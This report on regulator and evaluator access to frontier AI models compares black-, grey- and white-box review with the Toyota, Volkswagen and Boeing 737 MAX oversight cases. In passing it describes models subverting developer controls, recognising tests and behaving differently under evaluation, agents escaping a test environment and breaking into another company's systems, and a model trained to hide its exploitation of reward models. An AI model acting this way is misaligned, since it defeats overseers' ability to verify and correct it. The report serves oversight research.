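# Regulator access to model weights, training data and internal documentation

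## What regulators check and what they could be shown

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and someone else checks it before anyone decides to build, license or deploy the system. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, governments and AI companies have begun to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

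It is hard for a public authority to check a safety case for such a model because the company holds almost all the relevant material, including the model itself, its training data, test records and the memos in which staff weighed the risks. The problem of regulator access is how much of this material an authority must see, and in what form, before its approval is meaningful.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

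*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what the developer has to show, for example that a risk stays below a certain level. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports those claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and what protections are in place. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

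Their sketch of a safety case covers a model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. That claim is divided into smaller ones, each stating that the model falls short of a particular dangerous capability. The supporting evidence includes test reports, the scripts that produced them, the findings of outside attackers and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. The case allows a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. Beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

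Once a model is capable enough to do harm, its developer can no longer rely on inability arguments. It has to argue that its safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities against people. Checking these claims requires much more information from inside the company. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives four examples in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), all concerning subversion, where a model works to undermine its developer's controls. The developer should be able to claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it never occurred while staff used the model internally, and that monitors would catch the reasoning behind it. Questioning the finished model mainly helps to check the claim about tests. Checking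 the others requires training records, usage logs and the text in which the model reasons.

A developer's summary gives the conclusions of such a case and a selection of the evidence. If a company reports that its model did badly on a test of help with biological weapons, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, or the testers may not have tried very hard. The full transcripts could show which explanation is right, but a summary leaves them out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some developers report only results with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around them.

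*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. These problems can arise without dishonesty, because safety teams work under launch deadlines and the company that judges the risk also wants to release the model.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already taken. Feakins and colleagues worry that frontier AI is heading towards this, because in much of the work on AI safety cases the argument is assembled after development has finished. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because they passed test flights. If that is right, a reviewer (anyone who checks a safety case for a public authority) needs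 the model's development history as well as the model itself. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### The materials, in the order a company produces them

Developers build a model in stages. They collect an enormous amount of text and other data and train a network on it, which sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, add filters and monitoring, test it, and decide whether to release it. Each stage produces something a reviewer could request.

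| Material | What it is | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | The text, code, images and machine-written examples from which the model learns, with the rules for filtering them | Whether hazardous material slipped past the filters; whether test questions were in the data and inflated the scores |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights from successive moments in training | When a capability or a bad tendency appeared, and whether later training changed it |
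| Base model | The model after its initial training on the corpus, before any training in how to behave | What the model knows underneath its later manners |
| Helpful-only model | A version that follows instructions and has no training to refuse harmful ones | How much harm a user could do if the safeguards failed |
| Released model with safeguards | The version that customers use, with refusal training, filters and monitoring | How well the protections stand up to attack |
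| Test results and logs | Scores, full transcripts and test scripts, along with records of how the model behaved in use | Whether the testing was thorough; whether the model misbehaved outside the tests |
| Internal risk reports | The developer's own assessments, reviews and incident reports | What the company knew, how sure it was, and what it left out of the public version |

Several of these rows involve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer. Companies often hide or summarise this text. Charnock and colleagues value the raw version because it can help a tester distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit of ability.

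Until recently, outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI is an exception and has given outside teams early checkpoints ahead of release since GPT-4. But even a test before release can come late, because companies use new models internally first, and a reviewer who sees only the release candidate misses that period. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement.

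Internal documents can matter as much as models. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR says its evidence included items from an earlier review that were unavailable to readers of the published report: five passages missing from the public text, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

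### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Reviewers can have very different levels of access to the same model. The usual terms for these levels come from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

With black-box access, a reviewer sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat this as the minimum access an informative audit requires. It produces concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of the model's internal design. But testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Casper and colleagues report that such testing is unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and jailbreaks (prompts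 that defeat the safeguards). A developer who knows the test questions in advance can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The reviewer might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input).

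With white-box access, a reviewer can examine everything in the model, including its weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly, so a tester can use them to search systematically for an input that breaks the safeguards, where a black-box tester has to guess. The reviewer can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of data, to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its refusals hide. The reviewer doesn't need to own a copy of the model to do any of this. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement in which the reviewer can run any analysis through an interface while the weights stay with the company.

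Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, source code, logs and internal documents. It is separate from the other three kinds of access, so an authority could hold a complete copy of the weights and still be unable to examine how the company chose its data or what the company's own testers found.

Researchers apply these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also class access to checkpoints, helpful-only models and raw chains of thought as black-box, because the reviewer still only reads outputs. "Black-box" can therefore mean a chat with the public product or a fairly thorough examination of an unreleased model without safeguards. In May 2026, RUSI, a British security think tank, held a meeting of about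 40 specialists, where participants found that the field still had no shared working definition of access, according to *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*.

Models increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning they can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The RUSI participants thought this might force reviewers to look at raw reasoning and internal representations, because good behaviour in a test may no longer predict behaviour outside it. Companies have sometimes argued that a view of the internals adds nothing. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who cite this claim, call it unsubstantiated, and evaluation awareness has since weakened it further.

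### Regulators, state institutes and private evaluators

A regulator with legal powers can demand material and penalise a refusal. On-site inspection backed by such powers is long established. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites American statutes and rules that provide for it in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The regulator also makes the decision or can enforce it. However, regulators usually have too few people who understand frontier models well enough to know what to demand.

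State testing institutes have more of that expertise and less authority. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But CAISI works through "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press, so a company can refuse. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Even when a company agrees, testing time can be short. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

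Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research usually work under a contract with the company whose model they examine, though a public authority could appoint them or rely on their reports. The contract sets what they may see and publish. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists the terms: seven questions agreed in advance, no chance to query the main model involved, and a right for OpenAI to redact any non-public information.

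Brundage and colleagues nonetheless want private auditors to do most of the checking, while governments set standards and supervise. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that no single body should control oversight. The argument is persuasive, though several of them work for organisations that would do the auditing. They acknowledge the main objection, which is that today's evaluators rely on the companies they assess to give them access voluntarily, and sometimes to fund them.

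### What deeper access puts at risk

Deeper access lets reviewers find problems they would otherwise miss, but it also exposes more of the company's most valuable and most dangerous property to outsiders.

Some of that property is commercial. Data selection and training methods are trade secrets, and even grey-box access can leak them, since an analyst can infer features of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator who visits several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other material concerns private individuals, whose personal details can appear in training data and conversation records. Weights can also be stolen. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and try to train away its refusals, and no court order will reliably recover every copy. A helpful-only model doesn't need that training, and Charnock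 and colleagues raise the case of a malicious evaluator who asks one for help with a cyberattack.

These dangers are real, though companies also have an interest in stressing them. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's abilities through black-box queries alone, so no useful level of access is free of risk. They also found that deeper access brought diminishing returns in some simulated audits, which gives an authority reason to match its request to the claim it is checking. Charnock and colleagues believe that technical, legal and physical protections borrowed from other industries can likely contain most of the risk. Long experience supports this view for documents and supervised visits, but there is much less experience to support it for the weights of a frontier model.

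### Access in late 2026

By late 2026 companies still granted most access voluntarily, and most of it was black-box. Charnock, Williams and colleagues found in September that outside evaluations typically tested checkpoints through an API, an online channel for sending queries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes developers as deciding who gets access and how. The US government's framework for evaluating advanced models was also voluntary, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would show its details only to participating companies. A few arrangements gave evaluators more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information. In October Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access",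 as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, these organisations may see checkpoints, source code and training data, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

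## Regulators who could not see the software in cars and aircraft

Manufacturers used software to control throttles, exhaust systems and aircraft tail surfaces long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model. American regulators saw little of the code while overseeing these machines. Lawsuits, congressional inquiries and independent studies later revealed what had happened at Toyota, Volkswagen and Boeing, so it is possible to compare what each regulator saw with what it needed to see.

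### Toyota: four months with the code, then eighteen

From the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Some drivers reported that their cars sped up on their own. After a Lexus crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009, investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the pedal, and Toyota recalled cars for floor mats and sticking pedals. It remained unclear whether the electronics could also cause unintended acceleration. Koopman (2014) points out in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that the United States does not certify car software before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall after a defect appears on the road, but it had never examined Toyota's throttle software, and it asked NASA to do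 so.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes "unrestricted access" to the throttle system's design, engineers, drawings and source code, but the software team's working conditions were more restricted than that suggests. The team had from mid-April to mid-August 2010. It worked on computers supplied by Toyota in a company building in California, and later also at a law firm's offices, and agreed not to take away any code or design documents. Toyota cooperated closely, flying in specialists from Japan, meeting the team several times a day and answering more than 100 formal requests.

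The NASA team ran automated checkers over more than 280,000 lines of code, built models of the throttle functions and tested them against real hardware. It found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. But Toyota treated details of the processor as a trade secret, so the team had to use an approximate model of it to check the software's timing. The code also contained recursion, where a function ends up calling itself, which automated tools cannot fully analyse. The team traced one instance by hand and left others unexamined. In mid-July it began trying to run the whole program under automatic tests, but it got only intermediate results.

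NASA warned that its failure to find proof of an electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood omitted that warning when he announced the findings, declaring that "the verdict is in" and that no electronic cause existed.

Lawsuits against Toyota led to a longer examination. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs, spent about 18 months with three colleagues studying the code in a secure room in Maryland. One of the lawsuits, *Bookout v. Toyota*, concerned a 2007 crash in Oklahoma in which the driver of a 2005 Camry, Jean Bookout, was injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, was killed. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for the 2013 trial, Barr argued that NASA had worked from wrong information.

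The most serious example concerns memory, where radiation or an electrical fault can flip a bit and corrupt the stored data. NASA believed that the Camry had hardware to detect and correct such errors, and cited it, among other protections, when it rejected the theory that cosmic rays could open the throttle. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's main processor had no such protection and that NASA had been told otherwise. Koopman, who also testified for the plaintiffs, wrote that the incorrect information apparently came from Toyota. Ladkin (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, also understood from the testimony that the hardware was missing. None of this establishes whether anyone deliberately misled NASA.

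A similar problem affected the stack, the memory that running functions share, which can overwrite other data if it overflows. Toyota's analysis put maximum use at 1,688 of 4,096 bytes, or 41%, using a tool that could not account for recursion. NASA knew of that limitation. Barr calculated 94% even before adding recursion. His figure was higher because Toyota had left out about 350 functions and the operating system's own stack use. NASA also never received the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. A supplier, Denso, held that code, and Toyota had no copy.

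Barr's theory of the accident was that one corrupted bit could stop the task, or part of the program, that calculated the throttle angle. The same task ran all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described, so stopping it could disable them too. When the plaintiffs' experts stopped the task in a test car with a set speed of 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

The jury found "reckless disregard" and awarded $1.5 million for each victim, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and continued to deny that the system was flawed. Barr conceded that nobody could identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. In a separate class action, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that they had not been able to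 reproduce the problem under driving conditions.

NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016) objects that the software theories identified no precise cause and that artificially creating the supposed conditions had not produced sudden acceleration. The second objection is hard to reconcile with Barr's account of the test car. Responding to an earlier denial, Barr said the agency had never contacted him, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*. NHTSA added that its refusal to investigate was not a finding that no defect existed.

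Toyota's code appears to have had weaknesses that NASA missed, partly because NASA had wrong or missing information, but nobody has shown that they caused a particular crash. The dispute was also harder to settle because NASA's brief was to look for a fault that could explain the complaints, so it did not assess how Toyota had managed hazards during design. Koopman notes that NASA disclosed no written safety argument, or safety case, from the company. A safety case would have required Toyota to show that its protections worked, and unprotected memory would have counted against it even if it had never caused a crash.

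### Volkswagen: the laboratory and the road

Emissions regulators measured what came out of a car's exhaust while the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. They did not examine the software that controlled the engine. Volkswagen's diesel software detected the sequence and ran the pollution controls properly during the test. On the road it let the engine emit far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

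Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions without seeing any code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, had hired them to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how they fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and the road-testing method were probably not at fault.

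The measurements did not show the cause, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical excuses. In December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

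In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) collected firmware, the software stored in a car's engine computer, from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums. Their program searched it for curves of distance against time that matched official test cycles. They successfully analysed 924 firmware images spanning eight years. Of these, 406 contained a defeat device, and 333 of those had at least one active test profile. Firmware released on 3 December 2014, the month of the recall, also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers.

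This analysis established the mechanism and the scale, which road tests could not do. The researchers also had advantages that a regulator in 2010 would have lacked. Volkswagen had already confessed, so they knew roughly what to look for, and they had technical documents that had leaked onto the internet. Those documents described the test-recognition function as an engine acoustics function, so an inspector who had read only the paperwork might well have missed it.

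### Boeing 737 MAX: documents that no longer described the aircraft

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The system took its angle reading from a single sensor and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

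The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), unlike the emissions regulators, had to approve the design before sale and could have demanded any document about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an examination of the certification by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated key certification documents as MCAS changed and had never submitted MCAS for evaluation as one complete function. Information about the system was scattered through many documents, and the FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate.

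The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under American law it can authorise a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. According to the review, the FAA office that oversaw some 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation had about 45 staff. The review also reported signs that some Boeing employees in that organisation faced undue pressure from the company.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found concealment as well as disorder. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave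 MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that MCAS could now act at low speed.

Investigators found the fault from flight recorders and wreckage. Better information did not determine how the regulator would respond. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

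Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and must report changes that materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings on critical design features. It also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the Act prohibits interference with their work. Congress authorised money for more specialists but kept delegation. The reporting requirement directly addresses the problem of outdated MCAS documents, though the FAA still depends on the manufacturer to recognise that a change matters and report it.

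### No access, wrong documents, too little time

These cases combine three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A regulator that cannot see a company's software needs either access to it or a measurement that the company cannot control. Emissions authorities had no access to Volkswagen's software, and NASA had none to the code in Toyota's monitoring chip. A measurement exposed the problem at Volkswagen, but NASA had no equivalent because unintended acceleration was too rare to wait for. NASA put the rate of reports at about one per 1.4 billion miles, while Toyota had driven about 35 million miles in system tests, according to Koopman. At that rate, the tests covered about one-fortieth of the distance expected to produce a single event.

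Relying on outdated or false documents is in some ways worse than having no access, because the reviewer has no reason to keep looking. The FAA assessed a version of MCAS that Boeing had since changed, and NASA believed the Camry had memory protection that it apparently lacked. More documents of the same kind would not have helped. A reviewer has to compare at least some of the documents with the product, and the company must be required to correct them when the product changes. NASA had engine computers on its test benches, so in principle it could have tested the memory instead of accepting a description of it.

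A reviewer may also have the right material but too little time or expertise to use it. NASA had the Camry's main source code for four months, and the FAA had the power to examine MCAS but few people to do it. Barr's team had more than four times as long as NASA and found more, but it also could build on NASA's work, had the monitoring chip's code, and worked for clients who would benefit if the code was bad. An authority that wants similar persistence has to pay for it, as some governments have done with permanent teams that examine telecoms code.

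### How far the comparison with AI holds

Toyota's engineers wrote their program in a language that other engineers can read, so Barr could point to the variable that set the throttle angle and show that it had no backup copy. A reviewer with a language model's weights cannot find a line that makes the model refuse a dangerous request, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. Having the weights is therefore more like having the car than having its source code, because the reviewer can experiment on the model but cannot tell what it will do by reading the weights.

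The difference between reviewing source code and reviewing an AI model is smaller than it first appears. NASA could read Toyota's code but could not analyze it completely, and Barr counted more than 16 million combinations in which the Camry's 24 tasks could fail, far too many to test. A safety case for an AI model also relies on a good deal of ordinary software, such as filters, monitors and the controls on what a model may access. Reviewers can read that code, and the Camry is a close precedent for it. A monitor that fails together with the model it watches would have the same weakness that Barr described in Toyota's fail-safes.

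The Volkswagen case is the best support for the view that regulators can manage without access to software, but it depended on conditions few of which hold for frontier AI. A small team with portable instruments exposed a fraud that official tests had missed for years. The team was measuring a physical quantity with a legal limit, on cars that anyone could obtain, and the regulators who followed up could block the next year's models. No instrument measures how much an AI model would help someone build a weapon, outsiders cannot obtain models that a company uses only internally, and in most places no authority has to approve a model before its release. A model may also recognise tests without anyone having programmed it to, leaving no hidden routine for an investigator to find. The method of testing under conditions that the developer did not choose does carry over to AI.

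Boeing gave the 737 MAX's MCAS software more authority after writing the assessments on which its approval rested. Of the lessons in this section, this one depends least on whether anyone can read the software. AI companies can likewise expand what a model does after it has been reviewed, by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it act without asking permission. If reviewers examined a model as a chat assistant and the company then allowed it to change code on the company's servers, their findings would no longer describe the system in use.

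## Deciding how much access each safety claim requires

No single kind of access would have prevented the failures at Toyota, Volkswagen and Boeing. Reviewing an AI safety case may also require several kinds, because one case may combine claims about what a model can do, what it learned from, how it behaves when unmonitored and who can access the company's servers. The reviewer can take each claim separately, ask what evidence would show it to be false, and request the least access that could reveal that evidence.

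Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. One transcript in which the model gives that help would refute the claim. The reviewer therefore needs a version of the model that will answer such questions, and enough time to get its best answers. Reading the company's safety policy or having a copy of the whole training corpus would not be enough to determine whether the claim is true.

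The reviewer asks for the least access that would be enough to reveal a false claim, because any more would expose secrets and use up examination time. If a company refuses this access, the authority should treat the claim as unverified instead of settling for whatever material the company offers.

Whether a regulator should request the training procedure depends more on the safety claim being checked than on the depth of access. The procedure is arguably a company's most valuable intellectual property, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, yet the same procedure can produce many models that behave differently. A reviewer who sees it can make sanity checks but usually cannot draw precise conclusions about the finished model. It is therefore a poor thing to request when checking a claim about behaviour, but the relevant parts are indispensable for checking a claim that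 training never rewarded the model for deceiving its developer.

### How far queries can go

Querying a model is the easiest form of access to provide, and it is sometimes enough to test a safety claim. If a company claims that its model never gives a certain kind of harmful answer, a reviewer can refute the claim by finding one such answer, without seeing the model's internals. If every answer is harmless, the reviewer will find it much harder to know what to conclude.

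Suppose a reviewer sends 10,000 queries, drawn at random from the kind of traffic the model will receive, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. At that rate, a billion similar queries would produce about 300,000 failures. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so lowering it to one failure in a billion would take about three billion queries without a failure.

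Even this modest guarantee assumes that people will use the model the way the reviewer tested it. Attackers search for the rare input that works and reuse it, so a prompt that random testing would almost never hit could produce thousands of harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in testing as in use, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful.

Somewhat deeper access, to the model's output probabilities, makes the sampling more efficient. A reviewer who sees only text has to run the same prompt many times to estimate how often the model would give a particular rare answer. With the probabilities, the reviewer can calculate that answer's chance directly. Seeing the probabilities doesn't help with prompts and answers that nobody thought to check.

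### Six claims in a specimen safety case

The table applies the method to an imaginary company that wants to offer a new model to the public and makes six claims about it.

| Claim | What would show it false | Least access that could reveal it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has no dangerous capability | A version without safeguards completes a dangerous task after skilled prompting or further training | Queries to a helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, fine-tuning through an interface, and transcripts of the company's tests | Whether better prompting or tools would bring out more |
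| The safeguards work | An attack gets a harmful answer past them | Queries to the complete system, with the power to switch each filter on and off and see its response | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| The model has no hidden goals | It behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it, or its internals or training data point to a concealed aim | Raw and editable chain of thought, activations, and a search of the data used to shape its behaviour | A great deal, because no current method can rule out a hidden goal |
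| The company filtered out harmful data | Passages on excluded topics remain in the corpus | Controlled searches of the corpus, with the filtering rules and samples of what they removed | Harmful material that the searches do not recognise |
| The weights are secure | An outsider, or an employee without permission, could copy them | Security documents, access logs, staff interviews and permission to attempt a break-in | Attackers with more skill or time than the testers |
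| The tested model is the released one | The weights, filters or settings differ | Fingerprints of both sets of weights, deployment records, and repeated queries to the public version | Changes between checks |

A reviewer should first check that the tested model is the released one, because otherwise the other findings may describe a different product. The reviewer can compare cryptographic fingerprints, short codes computed from the model's files that change if even one number in the weights does. These don't cover the filters or instructions wrapped around the model, so the reviewer must compare those too. Brundage and colleagues also propose statistical signatures, patterns in a model's outputs that would let a reviewer check from outside, including after release, whether the public version matches the one examined. The FAA had no such check when Boeing expanded MCAS after assessing it.

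Claims about capability and claims about safeguards require different versions of the same model. A reviewer measuring capability wants a version without safeguards, while one measuring the safeguards needs the complete system first and then each layer by itself. If a filter blocks an attack, only a test with the filter off can show whether the model would have refused anyway. If it wouldn't have, the company's safety case may have counted two layers of protection when there is only one.

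Testing the model is a poor way to check its training data, and searching the data itself is more direct. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists a grey-box technique called membership inference, which tests from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training set. A positive result could expose a document that should have been filtered out, but a negative result shows little, and the reviewer must already have the document to run the test.

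A reviewer can check whether a model's weights are secure without any access to the model. This is the clearest case where deeper access to the model would make a review worse, because a copy of the weights would not show the reviewer who else can reach them and would give thieves another place to steal them from.

None of the six claims necessarily requires a reviewer to take away a copy of the weights, because de facto white-box access is enough for even the most demanding of them. The main advantage of holding a copy is that the company cannot watch the tests or alter the answers. Whether that is worth the added risk depends on how much the reviewer trusts the company and where the examination takes place.

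### Packaging requests into levels

Negotiating every item separately would be slow, so researchers have proposed standard packages. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each including everything in the level before it. They treat model access, information about the model, and time as separate aspects.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, and filters that the reviewer can turn off | Topics and sources excluded from training; the model's standing instructions and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; how its safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
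| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data, control over how the model picks words, output probabilities and filter responses | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods; settings and tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal of the reviewer's choosing, and direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

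Charnock and colleagues matched these levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. In January 2026, they considered AL2 "clearly within reach" of frontier companies, but knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The time column matters as much as the others. With three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Charnock and colleagues think deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule, since output probabilities give firmer results from fewer samples. But they warn against treating the three aspects as substitutes, because even the full dataset would not make up for how poorly queries find backdoors.

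*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, instead defines AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's conclusion. At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system, mostly through queries, and accepts much of what the company tells it. At AAL-2, auditors spend months or longer, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, and reproduce a sample of the company's own tests. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is a multiyear engagement with white-box access and authority to examine anything, which should catch most concealment. AAL-4 adds checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections, and should remain reliable even if the company is determined to cheat.

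Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million a year. They describe the uncertainty in these estimates as very high. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

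Levels make it easier to write a contract and to tell the public what reviewers saw, but they are less useful for deciding what access to request. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL3 for a large jump in capability, but a reviewer of a minor update may still need to search newly added training data, which AL1 does not include. In the specimen case, the security claim requires deep access to the organisation and none to the model. The assurance levels do help the authority consider whether it is looking for mistakes or for fraud, which a list of claims can miss.

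### What deeper access adds in the search for hidden goals

The hidden-goals claim is the hardest in the table to check. Researchers have used auditing games to test ways of checking it. One team gives a model a flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows what the flaw is, researchers can measure which kinds of access help the others find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, many of whom worked at Anthropic, ran an influential auditing game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The game used a model trained to exploit systematic errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the weights and training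 data, while the unsuccessful team could only query the model through an API.

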